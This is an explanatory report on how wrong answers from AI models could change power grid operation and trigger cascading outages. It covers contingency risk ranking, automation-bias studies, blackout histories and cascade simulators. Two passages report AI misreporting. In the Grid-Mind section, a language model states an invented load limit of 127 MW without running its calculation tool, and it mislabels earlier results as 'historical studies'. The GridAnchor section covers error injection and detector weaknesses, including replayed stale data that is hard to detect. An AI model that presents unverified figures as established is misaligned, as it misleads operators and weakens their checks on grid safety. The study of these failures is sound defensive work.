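Risk-based security assessment, which James McCalley and colleagues at Iowa State University developed around 2000, brings in the probability of each contingency. It needs a severity function, a rule that converts the condition of each line or bus into a number. A common one for overloads is zero up to 90% of the rating and then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at 100% and 3 at 120%. A line near its limit therefore counts for something, and there is no sudden jump when it crosses the limit. Other versions jump from 0 to 1 at the limit, or count only the percentage above it. The risk is then

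risk = Σ probability of contingency × severity of its result

Ranking contingencies by risk, calculated here as failures per year multiplied by megawatts of overload, can produce a different order from ranking them by severity alone. Suppose an exposed line fails twice a year and would cause an overload of 5 MW elsewhere, while a transformer fails once in 40 years and would cause an overload of 100 MW. The transformer ranks first by severity, but the line ranks first by risk, at 10 MW a year against 2.5.

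The second ranking may not be better. Operators can probably deal with 80 small overloads over 40 years, while a single very large one could start a cascade. Multiplying by probability makes sense only if the severity number already reflects how much worse the large overload is, and megawatts above a rating may not. The probabilities are also uncertain. Transformer failures are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate, and a storm can raise a line's failure rate many times over within an hour.

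*High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) combines failure frequencies with a severity of either 0 or 1. A contingency can count as severe because it splits the grid, leaves no workable generation schedule, or would make the grid unstable. The combined measure separates frequent failures from rare ones but gives barely severe and disastrous outcomes the same severity.

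All of these measures depend on the operating state. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, write severity as S(x, c), a function of the state x and the contingency c. They warn that rankings prepared in advance are unreliable because an outage that is harmless under light loading can be critical on a stressed grid.

### Three lines into one town

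Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, are a town's only source of power. An assistant wrongly advises the operator to open one, and the operator does. The table shows the flows before and after the line is opened, and the flow on the last line if another then fails.

| Demand | Three lines in service | After one is opened | After another fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 30 MW each | 45 MW each | 90 MW on one line |
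| 195 MW | 65 MW each | 97.5 MW each | 195 MW on one line |
| 240 MW | 80 MW each | 120 MW each | 240 MW on one line |

When the town's demand is 90 MW, the grid passes the N-1 test before and after the mistake, because the last remaining line could carry the whole demand alone. Opening the line uses up some spare capacity.

At 195 MW, the town also passes the N-1 test before the mistake, because two lines can share the demand at 97.5 MW each. After the opening, the two remaining lines carry those flows within their ratings, so an operator who looked only at present flows would find nothing wrong. But losing either line would now put 195 MW on the other, nearly twice its rating, and that line would probably disconnect too. Unless the operator has a remedy available, the grid has gone from normal to alert in the European classification.

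At 240 MW, the town's supply is insecure before anyone gives advice, because losing any line would overload the other two. The operator's switching has the same effect as that loss. It immediately loads both remaining lines to 120% of their ratings and puts the grid in the emergency state.

The same recommendation therefore has almost no effect at 90 MW, removes the protection against the next failure at 195 MW, and immediately causes overloads at 240 MW. After the opening, the two remaining lines can carry 200 MW together, and one can carry 100 MW if the other fails, so the town stays N-1 secure if demand is 100 MW or less. Between 100 and 200 MW, the mistake uses up the security margin, and above 200 MW it causes an immediate violation.

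The middle case applies to any N-1 secure grid. Such a grid stays within its limits after each listed outage, so it also stays within them after a wrong action that has the same effect as one of those outages. The damage is a loss of margin, which a check of present flows can't detect. To measure it, an engineer has to repeat the contingency analysis on the grid after the action. In the example at 195 MW, the overload after the worst next contingency rises from zero to 95 MW.

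This gives the operator time to recover. The next run of the contingency program, usually within five minutes, would list the loss of either remaining line as harmful, and the operator could close the opened line again. Another failure in the meantime is unlikely. If each line fails once a year on average, the chance that one of the two fails in a given hour is about 1 in 4,400, though it would be much higher in a storm. Recovery also depends on somebody reading the new results correctly, which is less certain if the operator relies on the same assistant to explain them.

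### When the margin does not help

N-1 security covers the loss of only one component. If the assistant advises opening two lines at 195 MW, or makes the same mistake twice before anyone restores the first line, the last line has to carry all the power. Testing all pairs in advance is rarely practical. For example, 9,000 single losses form about 40 million pairs, which would take more than four and a half days to test at a hundred power flows a second. Mai and colleagues report that N-1 is still the primary standard in operation and that operators rarely run exhaustive studies of multiple outages. Screening methods help, but the index for pairs in *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* captured only 83% of the highest-ranked pairs.

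Many wrong actions don't resemble any listed outage. An operator might shift generation to the wrong plant, adjust a transformer's taps in the wrong direction or switch off a capacitor that was holding up the voltage. Even closing a line can cause an overload, which a study that only removes components would never test. In the earlier triangular grid of buses A, B and C, if the direct line from A to C is open, all 90 MW flows through B on lines with plenty of capacity. Closing the direct line puts 60 MW on it, 10 MW more than its rating.

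Wrong data can make the N-1 result wrong. Suppose demand in the town is 195 MW and the model shows all three lines in service, but one is actually out. The program reports that the grid is secure. If the operator then opens a second line, the third immediately has to carry all 195 MW. Overbye lists four causes from the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, which affected about 50 million people. Three concern what people knew. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy didn't understand the weaknesses of its system and had too little awareness of its condition, and the regional reliability organisations didn't provide effective diagnostic support. The fourth was poor management of tree growth.

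The calculation also has limits when its data are correct. It compares the grid before a loss with the grid after it has settled, and assumes that the grid stays stable in between. Anderson and colleagues warn that losing a large generator or an important connection can cause oscillations that split the grid or disconnect more generators. A brief dip in voltage can set off an automatic scheme that the settled voltages wouldn't trigger. The program doesn't remove equipment that would trip next, so if a contingency starts a cascade, the calculated severity covers only the first round of overloads.

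Finally, "within limits" can include a temporary overload. The European Commission lets operators rely on short-term ratings after a contingency if they have prepared remedial actions and can complete them in the time allowed. On such a grid, a mistaken switching action could push a line above its permanent rating even though the grid had passed the N-1 test. The operator would then have only minutes to realise that the advice was wrong and correct the overload.

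## How a wrong answer becomes a change in the grid

A power-flow program can't take a sentence as input. To simulate a wrong answer, an engineer first has to work out what the operator would believe after reading it, what the operator would then do or fail to do, and how that would change the grid's operating state.

In the earlier example of a town with two supply lines, each line is rated at 100 MW and carries 70 MW on the coldest evening. The operator believes the assistant's wrong claim that either line could carry the whole load alone, and does nothing. Given a correct answer, the operator would have started a 40 MW generator in the town, cutting the flow on each line to 50 MW. The engineer therefore simulates the grid with and without the generator, removing one line each time. With the generator running, the remaining line carries 100 MW, exactly its rating. Without the generator,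 it has to carry 140 MW. The wrong answer leads to a 40 MW overload, but only if a line fails before somebody notices the error.

That figure compares the wrong answer with a correct one. If an operator without an assistant would also have missed the problem, the wrong answer left the grid no worse off than having no assistant.

### A chain of three probabilities

Most wrong answers probably never get as far as the grid. For one to do harm, somebody has to act on it, every check has to miss it, and the grid has to be in a state where it matters:

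P(harm | wrong answer) = P(acted on | wrong answer) × P(not caught | acted on) × P(state matters | acted on and not caught)

The vertical bar means "given". "Acted on" includes deciding to do nothing because of the answer. "Not caught" means no person or program corrects the decision in time. "State matters" means the decision worsens the physical result, either in the grid's state at that moment or after a contingency that might follow.

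Multiplying average rates can underestimate how often wrong answers do harm, because operators and checks probably perform worse when the grid is vulnerable. Suppose that, on quiet days, operators act on 40% of wrong answers and checks miss 10% of those. If the grid is vulnerable 5% of the time, multiplying these rates gives 2 harmful cases per 1,000 wrong answers. But if operators are short of time when the grid is vulnerable, they might act on 60% of the 50 wrong answers that arrive then. If checks miss 30% of those, 9 do harm, more than four times the estimate. The underestimate would be larger still if operators consult the assistant more often when something is going wrong.

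The chance of catching an error also depends on whether it leads to an action. Operators usually try a proposed action in simulation, and the reliability coordinator reviews it. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators who have time also save a snapshot of the whole grid and test the planned sequence of steps in a separate study program. All of these checks require a proposed action. When an operator decides to do nothing, only the next run of the contingency program or the coordinator's own analysis is likely to show that the decision was wrong.

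### What each kind of error changes

The table sorts advisory errors by the change an engineer would have to make in the simulator.

| Error | Equivalent grid change | What could catch it | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action recommended | The action itself, such as opening a line | A trial in simulation, or the coordinator's review | Yes, at once, as power moves to other lines |
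| Dangerous contingency missed (false-safe error) | A needed corrective action never happens | The contingency program's own list, or the coordinator's analysis | Not until the contingency occurs, then possibly a long way |
| Wrong limit or capacity | If too high, flow or demand above the true limit; if too low, needless redispatch | A power flow and N-1 study, or a second source for the limit | Often local, but wide if the limit guards against cascading |
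| Wrong component named | The wrong equipment changes, and the original problem remains | A trial in simulation, or an operator who knows the equipment | Yes, it can affect two places |
| Reversed sign or direction | The opposite of the change the grid needed | An operator's sense of direction, or a trial | As far as the correct action would have reached |
| Outdated data | An action that suited an earlier state | A time stamp, or a fresh calculation | Depends on what has changed since |
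| False alarm | Needless redispatch or load shed | The contingency program | Mostly a cost, unless customers lose power |
| Error in the explanation only | None at the time | A reader who knows the subject | Only through later decisions |

Anderson and colleagues explain that an experienced operator knows without calculating that switching in a capacitor raises the local voltage, but finds it very hard to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual condition. Operators are therefore likely to notice when advice gets the direction of a change wrong, but may not notice when the direction is right and the number of megawatts is wrong.

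Reversals are worth catching because they do more damage than inaction. In the triangular grid of buses A, B and C, suppose A generates 75 MW and B generates 15 MW for the customers at C. The direct line from A to C then carries 55 MW, 5 MW above its rating. Moving 15 MW of generation from A to B would remove the overload, while moving 15 MW from B to A would double the overload to 10 MW.

Three-way communication, a safeguard for switching instructions, can miss the error when an AI assistant names the wrong component. The operator gives the instruction, the field crew repeats it, and the operator confirms it. This shows that the crew heard correctly, but if the operator has already accepted the wrong line from the assistant, both sides will confirm the wrong line.

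False alarms rarely endanger the grid directly, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that they often lead people to stop using an aid. An operator who has dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss a real warning. The harm then comes from ignoring a correct answer, so scoring each wrong answer separately would miss it.

### GridAnchor's eight types

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, tested a version of this chain with no people in it. They simulated a rural distribution feeder (a local network that branches out from a substation) and had three AI agents run it in 15-minute steps. One agent forecast demand and renewable output, and another estimated the voltages. The third, a very small language model trained for this job, decided how much to charge the batteries and how much renewable generation to cut back. The simulated feeder carried out its decisions directly.

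The study sorts the agents' errors into eight types. Six corrupt individual values, for example by inventing a number, getting a unit or scale wrong, reversing a sign, repeating old data, or swapping values between two locations. Another is a slow drift away from the true value, and the last is an explanation that contradicts the agent's own action. Reversed signs, old data, swaps and contradictory explanations match rows of the table above, and an invented number or a unit error could produce a wrong limit.

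Bahi and Masrur's study has no counterpart to a missed contingency. The agents send a fixed set of numbers at every step, so they can't leave an item out of a list unnoticed, and the simulation checks present voltages but not the effect of the next failure. Bahi and Masrur also classify errors by how a message went wrong, while the table classifies them by what changes in the grid. A single mistake in units could cause a harmful action, a false alarm or a false-safe error, depending on which number it affects and in which direction.

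Their program injects errors on test days by giving each quiet step a 10% chance of starting an episode. It picks an agent (the forecaster with 40% probability, each of the others with 30%), then a type of error that applies to that agent, a severity, and a duration of one to four steps. Agents further down the chain treat the corrupted message as true. The researchers then rerun those agents with true inputs and attribute the errors that disappear to the corrupted message. The same method would work for advice by comparing an operator's decisions with and without the wrong sentence.

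GridAnchor's detector compares the agents' numbers with meter readings and an approximate physical model of the feeder, and a trained network turns the mismatches into scores. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the detector caught 81.4% of the corrupted messages. Its performance varied widely by type of corruption. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on reversed signs and 0.89 on swaps in one training run, but averaged only 0.58 on false explanations, 0.44 on drifts and 0.22 on replays of old data.

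Old data are hard to detect this way because they were physically consistent when they were new. Another detector, which recomputed the messages with several independently trained models, scored above 0.93 on every type but tended to flag changes too small to matter. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well. For outdated advice, recalculating from fresh measurements is probably a better defence than checking whether the numbers are physically plausible.

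Bahi and Masrur then had the agents run the feeder in three 16-day simulations. Without a detector, only 3 of the 257 episodes injected into the forecaster or the voltage estimator led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's message. In the worst case, a unit or scale error raised the voltage at seven buses to as much as 1.067 times normal, above the limit of 1.05.

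With GridAnchor switched on, all voltages stayed within their permitted range. A simple filter that adjusted every proposed action to fit the limits, without checking for errors, did equally well on voltage but discarded about 50% more renewable energy than GridAnchor (50.0 MWh against 32.7 MWh). If only some of the advice can be checked, these results support checking the final action rather than every number that led to it.

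The study's result of 3 in 257 can't be applied to a transmission control room. The agents could only adjust batteries and renewable output, whereas an operator can open a line. The study also counted an action as unsafe only if it immediately broke a limit, so an action that used up the margin for the next failure would have counted as safe.

The dispatcher's own errors were mostly harmless. Over 52 test days without injected errors, it made 18 errors in stating the total power it was cutting back and chose an unsafe action once. A text-based score that counted every false statement equally would come almost entirely from those 18 errors.

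### A limit of 3.9 MW reported as 127 MW

Grid-Mind is an experimental assistant for connection studies, in which engineers determine whether the grid can take a new generator or a large new customer. Shamseldein (2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave about 127 MW as the maximum load at bus 14 of the public 118-bus test system without running the tool that calculates such limits. The tool tests a load in the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the limit, and repeats until it has narrowed the answer to within 1 MW. The model's answer was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

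The wrong limit affects the grid only if somebody connects a load because of it. The right and wrong limits would both lead to approval of a 3 MW request and refusal of a 150 MW request. The error matters only for requests between 3.9 and 127 MW, where it is equivalent to adding a load of the requested size at bus 14.

The factor of 33 is also a poor guide to severity. By default, Grid-Mind's N-1 stage rejects a project that would cause any new failure after a contingency. It could therefore reject a 5 MW load that pushes one voltage slightly out of range after one particular outage, and also a 120 MW load that might do far more. An engineer would have to simulate both loads to compare their effects.

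In the work Grid-Mind is meant for, a routine study would stop the error. A proposed connection goes through an AC power flow and then an N-1 study, and approval depends on the results, whatever the model has said in conversation. There is also plenty of time to catch the error, as average study durations in the United States have grown from 2.1 to 5.0 years, according to figures Shamseldein cites.

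Harm is more plausible when nobody has planned a study. Suppose an operator wants to relieve a line by moving 50 MW of demand to this bus for one evening. The operator asks the assistant whether the bus can take it, is told that it can take 127 MW, and orders the switching. Running a power flow first would probably reveal the problem in seconds. Otherwise, the next contingency run might show new violations within five minutes. That is soon enough if the grid has only lost margin, but perhaps too late if the extra demand immediately causes a severe overload or low voltage.

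Shamseldein added three defences. The model's instructions forbid it to give figures for particular equipment unless a tool has produced them. A fixed rule sends capacity questions to the tool, bypassing the model. A scanner adds a warning to replies that contain numbers but were written without an analytical tool. The rule is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, but it covers only the questions it recognises.

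The test of these defences was too small to show whether they work. With the rule and the scanner switched off, DeepSeek-R1 and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, each called the tool for all eight capacity questions and invented no numbers, so the defences had no errors to prevent. Zero errors in eight attempts is also compatible with a true error rate of about 30%.

Grid-Mind's model also sometimes mislabeled results from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies". This could weaken the human check, because an operator who thinks past studies support a number has less reason to run a new study.

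### Whether people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* calls commission and omission. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to open the wrong line, and omission errors when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, as after a false-safe error. The review in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure of commission that counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

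Most of the numbers come from medicine. One randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

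This average covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the flawed cases, the drop on those was about 28 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An operator could come to trust an assistant in the same way after it has been right for months.

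The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If operators have to copy bus numbers into another program to test a piece of advice, some will skip the test.

The few studies with grid experts suggest the opposite. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends actions for harmful contingencies. The only participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, solved each scenario once with the tool and once without it, in trials of about ten minutes. He often disregarded the tool's recommendations and performed about the same with it as without it. In five of the six scenarios, he trusted the tool less than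 the written procedures. The tool identified equipment by bus number, whereas operators use substation names, and its suggestions departed from normal practice.

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) gave operations engineers an AI recommender on the 118-bus system and scored each set of corrective actions by its cost and risk. The engineers with the recommender did better than the recommender alone in 83% of scenarios, so they were evidently improving on its advice instead of copying it. They did at least as well as an engineer working without it in only 57% of scenarios.

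These results are only partly reassuring. One expert ignoring an unfamiliar prototype over three days is weak evidence of how operators would respond to a fluent assistant they have used for a year. Neither experiment involved a language model, and neither reports how often people followed wrong recommendations.

The way an assistant presents its advice may reduce blind reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely on AI less blindly if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. It adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions, an AI tool already used in a transmission control room, lets the operator choose among several plans for relieving overloaded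 lines. Having several plans could prompt an operator to compare them, but they may all rest on the same wrong data.

### August 2003

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 began with missing information and inaction, not with a wrong command from a computer. It affected an area with 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

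FirstEnergy's alarm software failed on August 14, 2003. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) records that operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect why. Contact with overgrown trees put four of the company's lines out of service that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, concludes that FirstEnergy didn't respond to the loss of its lines because it lacked the information or insight to see that it had to act. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00, when outages started to cascade.

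FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, so they did nothing. The checks that might have corrected them were also missing. FirstEnergy did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis, and it had no back-up tools for monitoring its grid. Its computer support staff and operators had no effective procedure for keeping each other informed. The regional reliability coordinator's state estimator lacked live data from a neighbouring utility's line.

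Treating checks as independent would therefore be a mistake. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten will all miss only one in a thousand, but if they share the same faulty data, all three may miss the same one in ten. An assistant adds no protection if it reads from the same data as the displays it is supposed to back up.

A language model could make this kind of failure harder to notice, because an assistant connected to a frozen data feed could keep producing new, fluent summaries after the grid has changed. A quiet alarm screen may eventually seem odd to someone, as it did in 2003, though by then it was far too late.

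The blackout shows that inaction based on missing information can have very severe results. No AI was involved, so it can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would cause such a failure. The Task Force also blamed poor voltage criteria and inadequate planning studies, and better alarms might not have been enough to prevent the blackout.

### Which probabilities have numbers

Benchmarks such as PS-HalluBench have measured how often language models give wrong answers about grids. There is much less evidence about the later steps by which a wrong answer leads to a change in the grid.

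The trial with physicians is the closest evidence involving a language model on how likely people are to act on a wrong answer. It measured the loss of diagnostic accuracy, which is related to the share of wrong recommendations that people adopt but not the same. None of the studies above measured that share for grid operators using a language model.

GridAnchor helps estimate the chance that nothing catches the error. It reports detection rates for automatic checks on a tiny language model in simulation. Grid-Mind's eight questions are too few to add much. None of this work gives detection rates for the checks that a control room relies on, namely the operator's own simulations and the coordinator's review.

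The chance that the grid is in a state where the error matters is the easiest to estimate, because estimating it doesn't require a language model. A utility could take a year of saved operating states, apply the grid change equivalent to the error to each, and repeat the contingency analysis. This would give the share of the year in which the error matters. To turn that share into the probability in the chain, the utility would also need a record of when operators consult the assistant and when they follow its advice.

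Measuring the two human links requires experiments with deliberately wrong advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a suitable basic design in another industry. It divided 92 participants into four equal groups in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant and gave one group AI support. If checks miss 10% of the errors that operators act on, a grid version would need about 140 such errors to measure that rate to within five percentage points. That would take about 1,750 trials, or roughly 290 hours in the simulator at ten minutes each, if one answer in five is wrong, so that participants don't come to expect errors, and they act on 40% of the wrong ones.

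## Simulating cascading outages

Once an engineer has translated a wrong answer into a change in the grid, a power flow calculation shows which lines the change would overload. An overload harms customers only if the overloaded equipment disconnects and they lose power. The size of the overload is a poor guide to how many megawatts they lose.

Two of the earlier examples have the same initial overload but end differently. In the triangular grid of buses A, B and C, the direct line from A to C is loaded to 120% of its rating. If it trips, the power takes the route through B and nobody loses supply. In the town with three supply lines and 240 MW of demand, opening one line loads each of the other two to 120%. If those trip, the town loses all 240 MW. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to use a cascade simulator, which continues the calculation past the first overload.

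### The basic algorithm

Many cascade simulators use DC power flow, because it is fast and always has a solution on a connected, balanced grid. Cetinay, Soltan and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effects of Failures in Power Grids*, describe a typical version:

1. Remove the lines that have failed.
2. Check whether the grid has split into islands, which are parts with no connection between them.
3. Balance each island. An island with no generation or no demand goes dead. In any other, reduce generation or demand until the two are equal.
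4. Solve a power flow for each live island.
5. Trip every line whose flow exceeds its capacity.
6. If any line tripped, return to step 1. If none did, stop and record how much demand the grid has lost.

Suppose the town's demand is 300 MW and a generator inside the town supplies 60 MW of it, so the three lines bring in 240 MW. An operator follows bad advice and opens one line. On the first pass, the grid is still connected, and the two remaining lines carry 120 MW each. Both exceed their 100 MW ratings and trip. On the second pass, the town is an island with 60 MW of generation and 300 MW of demand, so the simulator cuts every customer's demand by 80%. It also cuts generation outside the town by 240 MW. No line is overloaded now, and the simulator records 240 MW of load shed.

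Somebody has to choose the rules in steps 3 and 5. Instead of cutting all demand by the same fraction, a simulator can disconnect whole generators or whole loads, starting with the smallest. It can also trip lines by chance. In one such rule, a line is safe up to a flow ξ, certain to trip at its capacity c, and in between has the probability

p = (flow − ξ) / (c − ξ)

in each round. Cetinay and colleagues set ξ at 80% of capacity, so a line at 90% has an even chance of tripping every time the loop runs. That seems high for a line within its rating.

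The simulation does not include an operator, so the 240 MW is the loss if nobody steps in. A real operator who saw both of the town's lines at 120% could disconnect 40 MW of demand, bringing each line back to 100 MW and keeping the other 260 MW supplied. *Towards Statistical Methods for Minimizing Effects of Failure Cascades* (Liu and Ilic, 2022) puts the time available between failures at up to 15 minutes. In one of its experiments on a 30-bus test grid, an optimiser chose which demand to cut while keeping every line within its limit, so no further lines failed. Assuming that nobody steps in may be fair for an advisory error, since the assistant has misled the person who would have to do so.

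### Voltage, relays and time

An AC cascade simulator runs the same loop with AC power flow, so it counts reactive power towards each line's loading and calculates voltages. Small differences between the AC and DC simulations in the first round can grow. Cetinay and colleagues show this with a cascade that begins with one failed line on the 118-bus test grid. Two lines that stay within their limits in the DC simulation immediately overload in the AC simulation. By the end, the AC cascade has cut off 62% of the grid's 4,242 MW demand, compared with 42% in the DC cascade.

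The simulator also needs a rule for AC power flows that don't solve. Cetinay and colleagues reduce demand in the affected island until the equations solve or no demand is left.

Both versions jump from one settled state to the next. A dynamic simulator follows the grid through time, including the speed of each generator and the timers in the protective relays. The best documented is COSMIC, which Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) describe in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*. It has three kinds of relay that trip lines, responding to high current, to signs of a nearby fault, and to temperature. Two more kinds shed a quarter of a bus's original demand if its voltage or frequency stays too low for half a second. For temperature, COSMIC uses

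dT/dt = r F² − k T

where T is how much hotter the line is than the surrounding air, F is its current, and r and k set how fast it heats and cools. A line just above its limit takes much longer to trip than one far above it, whereas the basic algorithm trips both at once.

Timing also determines whether anyone can intervene. In one COSMIC run on a 39-bus test grid, two lines fail three seconds after the start. Power swings for almost 52 seconds, but no other line trips. Then, within one second, relays trip six more lines and shed 189 MW, and the grid breaks into three islands, one of which blacks out. A contingency program that runs every five minutes would probably have produced no results between the first failures and the breakup.

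Dynamic simulators are more realistic but require more assumptions, such as how demand responds when voltage falls. An electric heater draws less power, which helps the grid, while other equipment keeps drawing almost the same amount. Song and colleagues simulated the same 1,200 double outages under four versions of this response, and the average loss ranged from 644 to 889 MW. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022) point out in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* that dynamic simulators also need data on generators, their controllers and relay settings that are often unavailable. The simulators are also slow. Dai and colleagues needed 14.8 hours on a desktop computer to simulate 1,000 double outages on a 200-bus grid.

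### A few cases supply most of the average

Song and colleagues simulated their 1,200 outages by removing random pairs of lines from a 2,383-bus model based on the Polish grid and adjusted to pass the N-1 test for lines. In one batch, 1,081 pairs caused no further events and 88 caused at least one. COSMIC couldn't solve the equations for the other 31, so it counted those pairs as complete blackouts.

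Almost none of these cases had a loss near the lowest average, 644 MW. About 2.5% of the pairs lost the entire 24,602 MW, which contributes about 615 MW to that average, and all the other pairs together contribute about 29 MW.

Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because very large values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. Records of real blackouts have the same pattern. A common description is a power law:

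P(loss > x) = C / x^α

C is a constant, and α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. Losses between 100 and 1,000 MW then add the same amount to the average as losses between 1,000 and 10,000 MW, because the smaller losses are far more frequent. If α is below 1, the largest blackouts contribute most of the average, which is finite only because a loss cannot exceed the grid's total demand.

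Average severity is hard to estimate when rare cases account for most of the lost load. Suppose following advice A always causes a loss of 20 MW, while following advice B causes no loss in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a loss of 20,000 MW in the remaining one. Both average 20 MW. An engineer who simulates 500 random cases of advice B has a 61% chance of missing the disaster and concluding that the advice is harmless. If the disaster turns up once, the estimate is 40 MW, twice the true figure.

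Dai and colleagues report two measures besides the average. Value at risk is the loss that 95% of cases stay below, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5%. On their 200-bus grid, which has 1,480 MW of demand, the average was 47 MW, the value at risk 246 MW and the conditional value at risk 418 MW. The worst 5% of cases therefore accounted for about 44% of the average. This is a much lighter tail than COSMIC's, though the grid and simulator were different.

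The average settled after about 1,000 simulations on the 200-bus grid. On a 2,000-bus grid it was still rising after 2,000 simulations, and testing every pair of outages there would take about two million. The average was also the measure most sensitive to the simulator's time step. Lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.3 seconds lowered the average from 47 to 40 MW because the simulator skipped some small events. The value at risk and conditional value at risk hardly changed.

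### How far simulators agree

Song and colleagues simulated the same outages in COSMIC and a DC simulator. They used the 1,200 random pairs, and then 336 critical pairs that had caused large blackouts in earlier work with the DC simulator.

| Result | COSMIC | DC simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss, random pairs | 24,602 MW | 2,639 MW |
| Share of random pairs with that loss | 2.5% | 0.08% |
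| Average loss, critical pairs | 23,873 MW | 3,040 MW |
| Average number of lines tripped, critical pairs | 7.5 | 26.7 |

The largest losses differ by a factor of nine. The DC simulator trips more than three times as many lines in the critical cases, yet loses far less demand. Much of this difference arises because COSMIC assumes that a whole island has blacked out when it can't solve the island's equations. Song and colleagues caution that this assumption may exaggerate how often very large blackouts happen.

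Leaving out the unsolved cases would be no safer, since some may be real voltage collapses. But the average loss over the random pairs depends almost entirely on how those cases are treated. If they counted as no loss, the average would fall from 644 MW to about 29 MW.

Song and colleagues also compared which lines failed. For each critical pair, they divided the number of lines that tripped in both simulators by the number that tripped in either. The result averaged 0.19, where 1 means identical sets. The score is low partly because the lists differ in length. A list of 7.5 lines contained entirely within a list of 26.7 would still score only 0.28. For the first ten outages, the score rose to 0.35, about the same as for two ten-line lists that share five lines. Song and colleagues describe the simulators as largely agreeing in this early phase, which is generous, although some cascades did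 match perfectly.

In Cetinay and colleagues' comparison of AC and DC cascades, the two versions also agreed well at the start and poorly later. After a single line failure on a Polish test grid, their line outage distribution factors differed by less than 0.05 in about 98% of cases. After two failures, the share of demand still served at the end differed by more than 0.4 in 60% of cascades, and the DC version usually gave the higher share. All of these cascades began with lines that carried more than the average flow, so the gap may be smaller for pairs chosen at random. The two versions lost similar numbers of lines, but on large grids they differed in which lines failed most often.

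Dai and colleagues found that their DC simulator, like Song's, produced longer cascades than the dynamic simulator and underestimated demand losses, though in their case the underestimated losses were the smaller ones. They attribute the longer cascades to the rule in step 5, which trips all overloaded lines together. The dynamic simulator trips the most overloaded lines first, and the load shedding that follows can relieve the rest.

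Even simulators of the same general type give different results. In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) ran several widely used tools that model a cascade as a series of steady states on the same public test grid, RTS-96. They compared expected demand loss, the spread of losses and the lines each tool identified as critical. The results shared some trends but differed enough that the choice of tool could change an engineer's recommendations. Two utilities that weighted advisory errors with different tools could therefore rank the same two assistants differently.

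### Checking simulators against real blackouts

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues in a working group of the engineering association IEEE, explains why it is difficult to use real blackouts to find out which simulator is right. A cascade depends on many thresholds, and a line that trips in one run may narrowly avoid tripping in another. Even the real grid could respond differently to the same fault on two successive days. The working group therefore considers it too strict to require a simulator to reproduce a blackout exactly. A simulator tuned to reproduce one blackout may also do badly on the next, and utilities rarely publish complete data.

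The working group suggests comparing statistics instead, such as the distribution of blackout sizes. This is reasonable for estimating a region's overall risk, but it is much weaker support for a severity weight, which concerns a single change to a single operating state. A simulator could produce the right number of large blackouts while linking them to the wrong outages.

A real blackout can reveal something simpler, namely that a simulator lacks the mechanism that caused it.

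### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. According to the trade outlet Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

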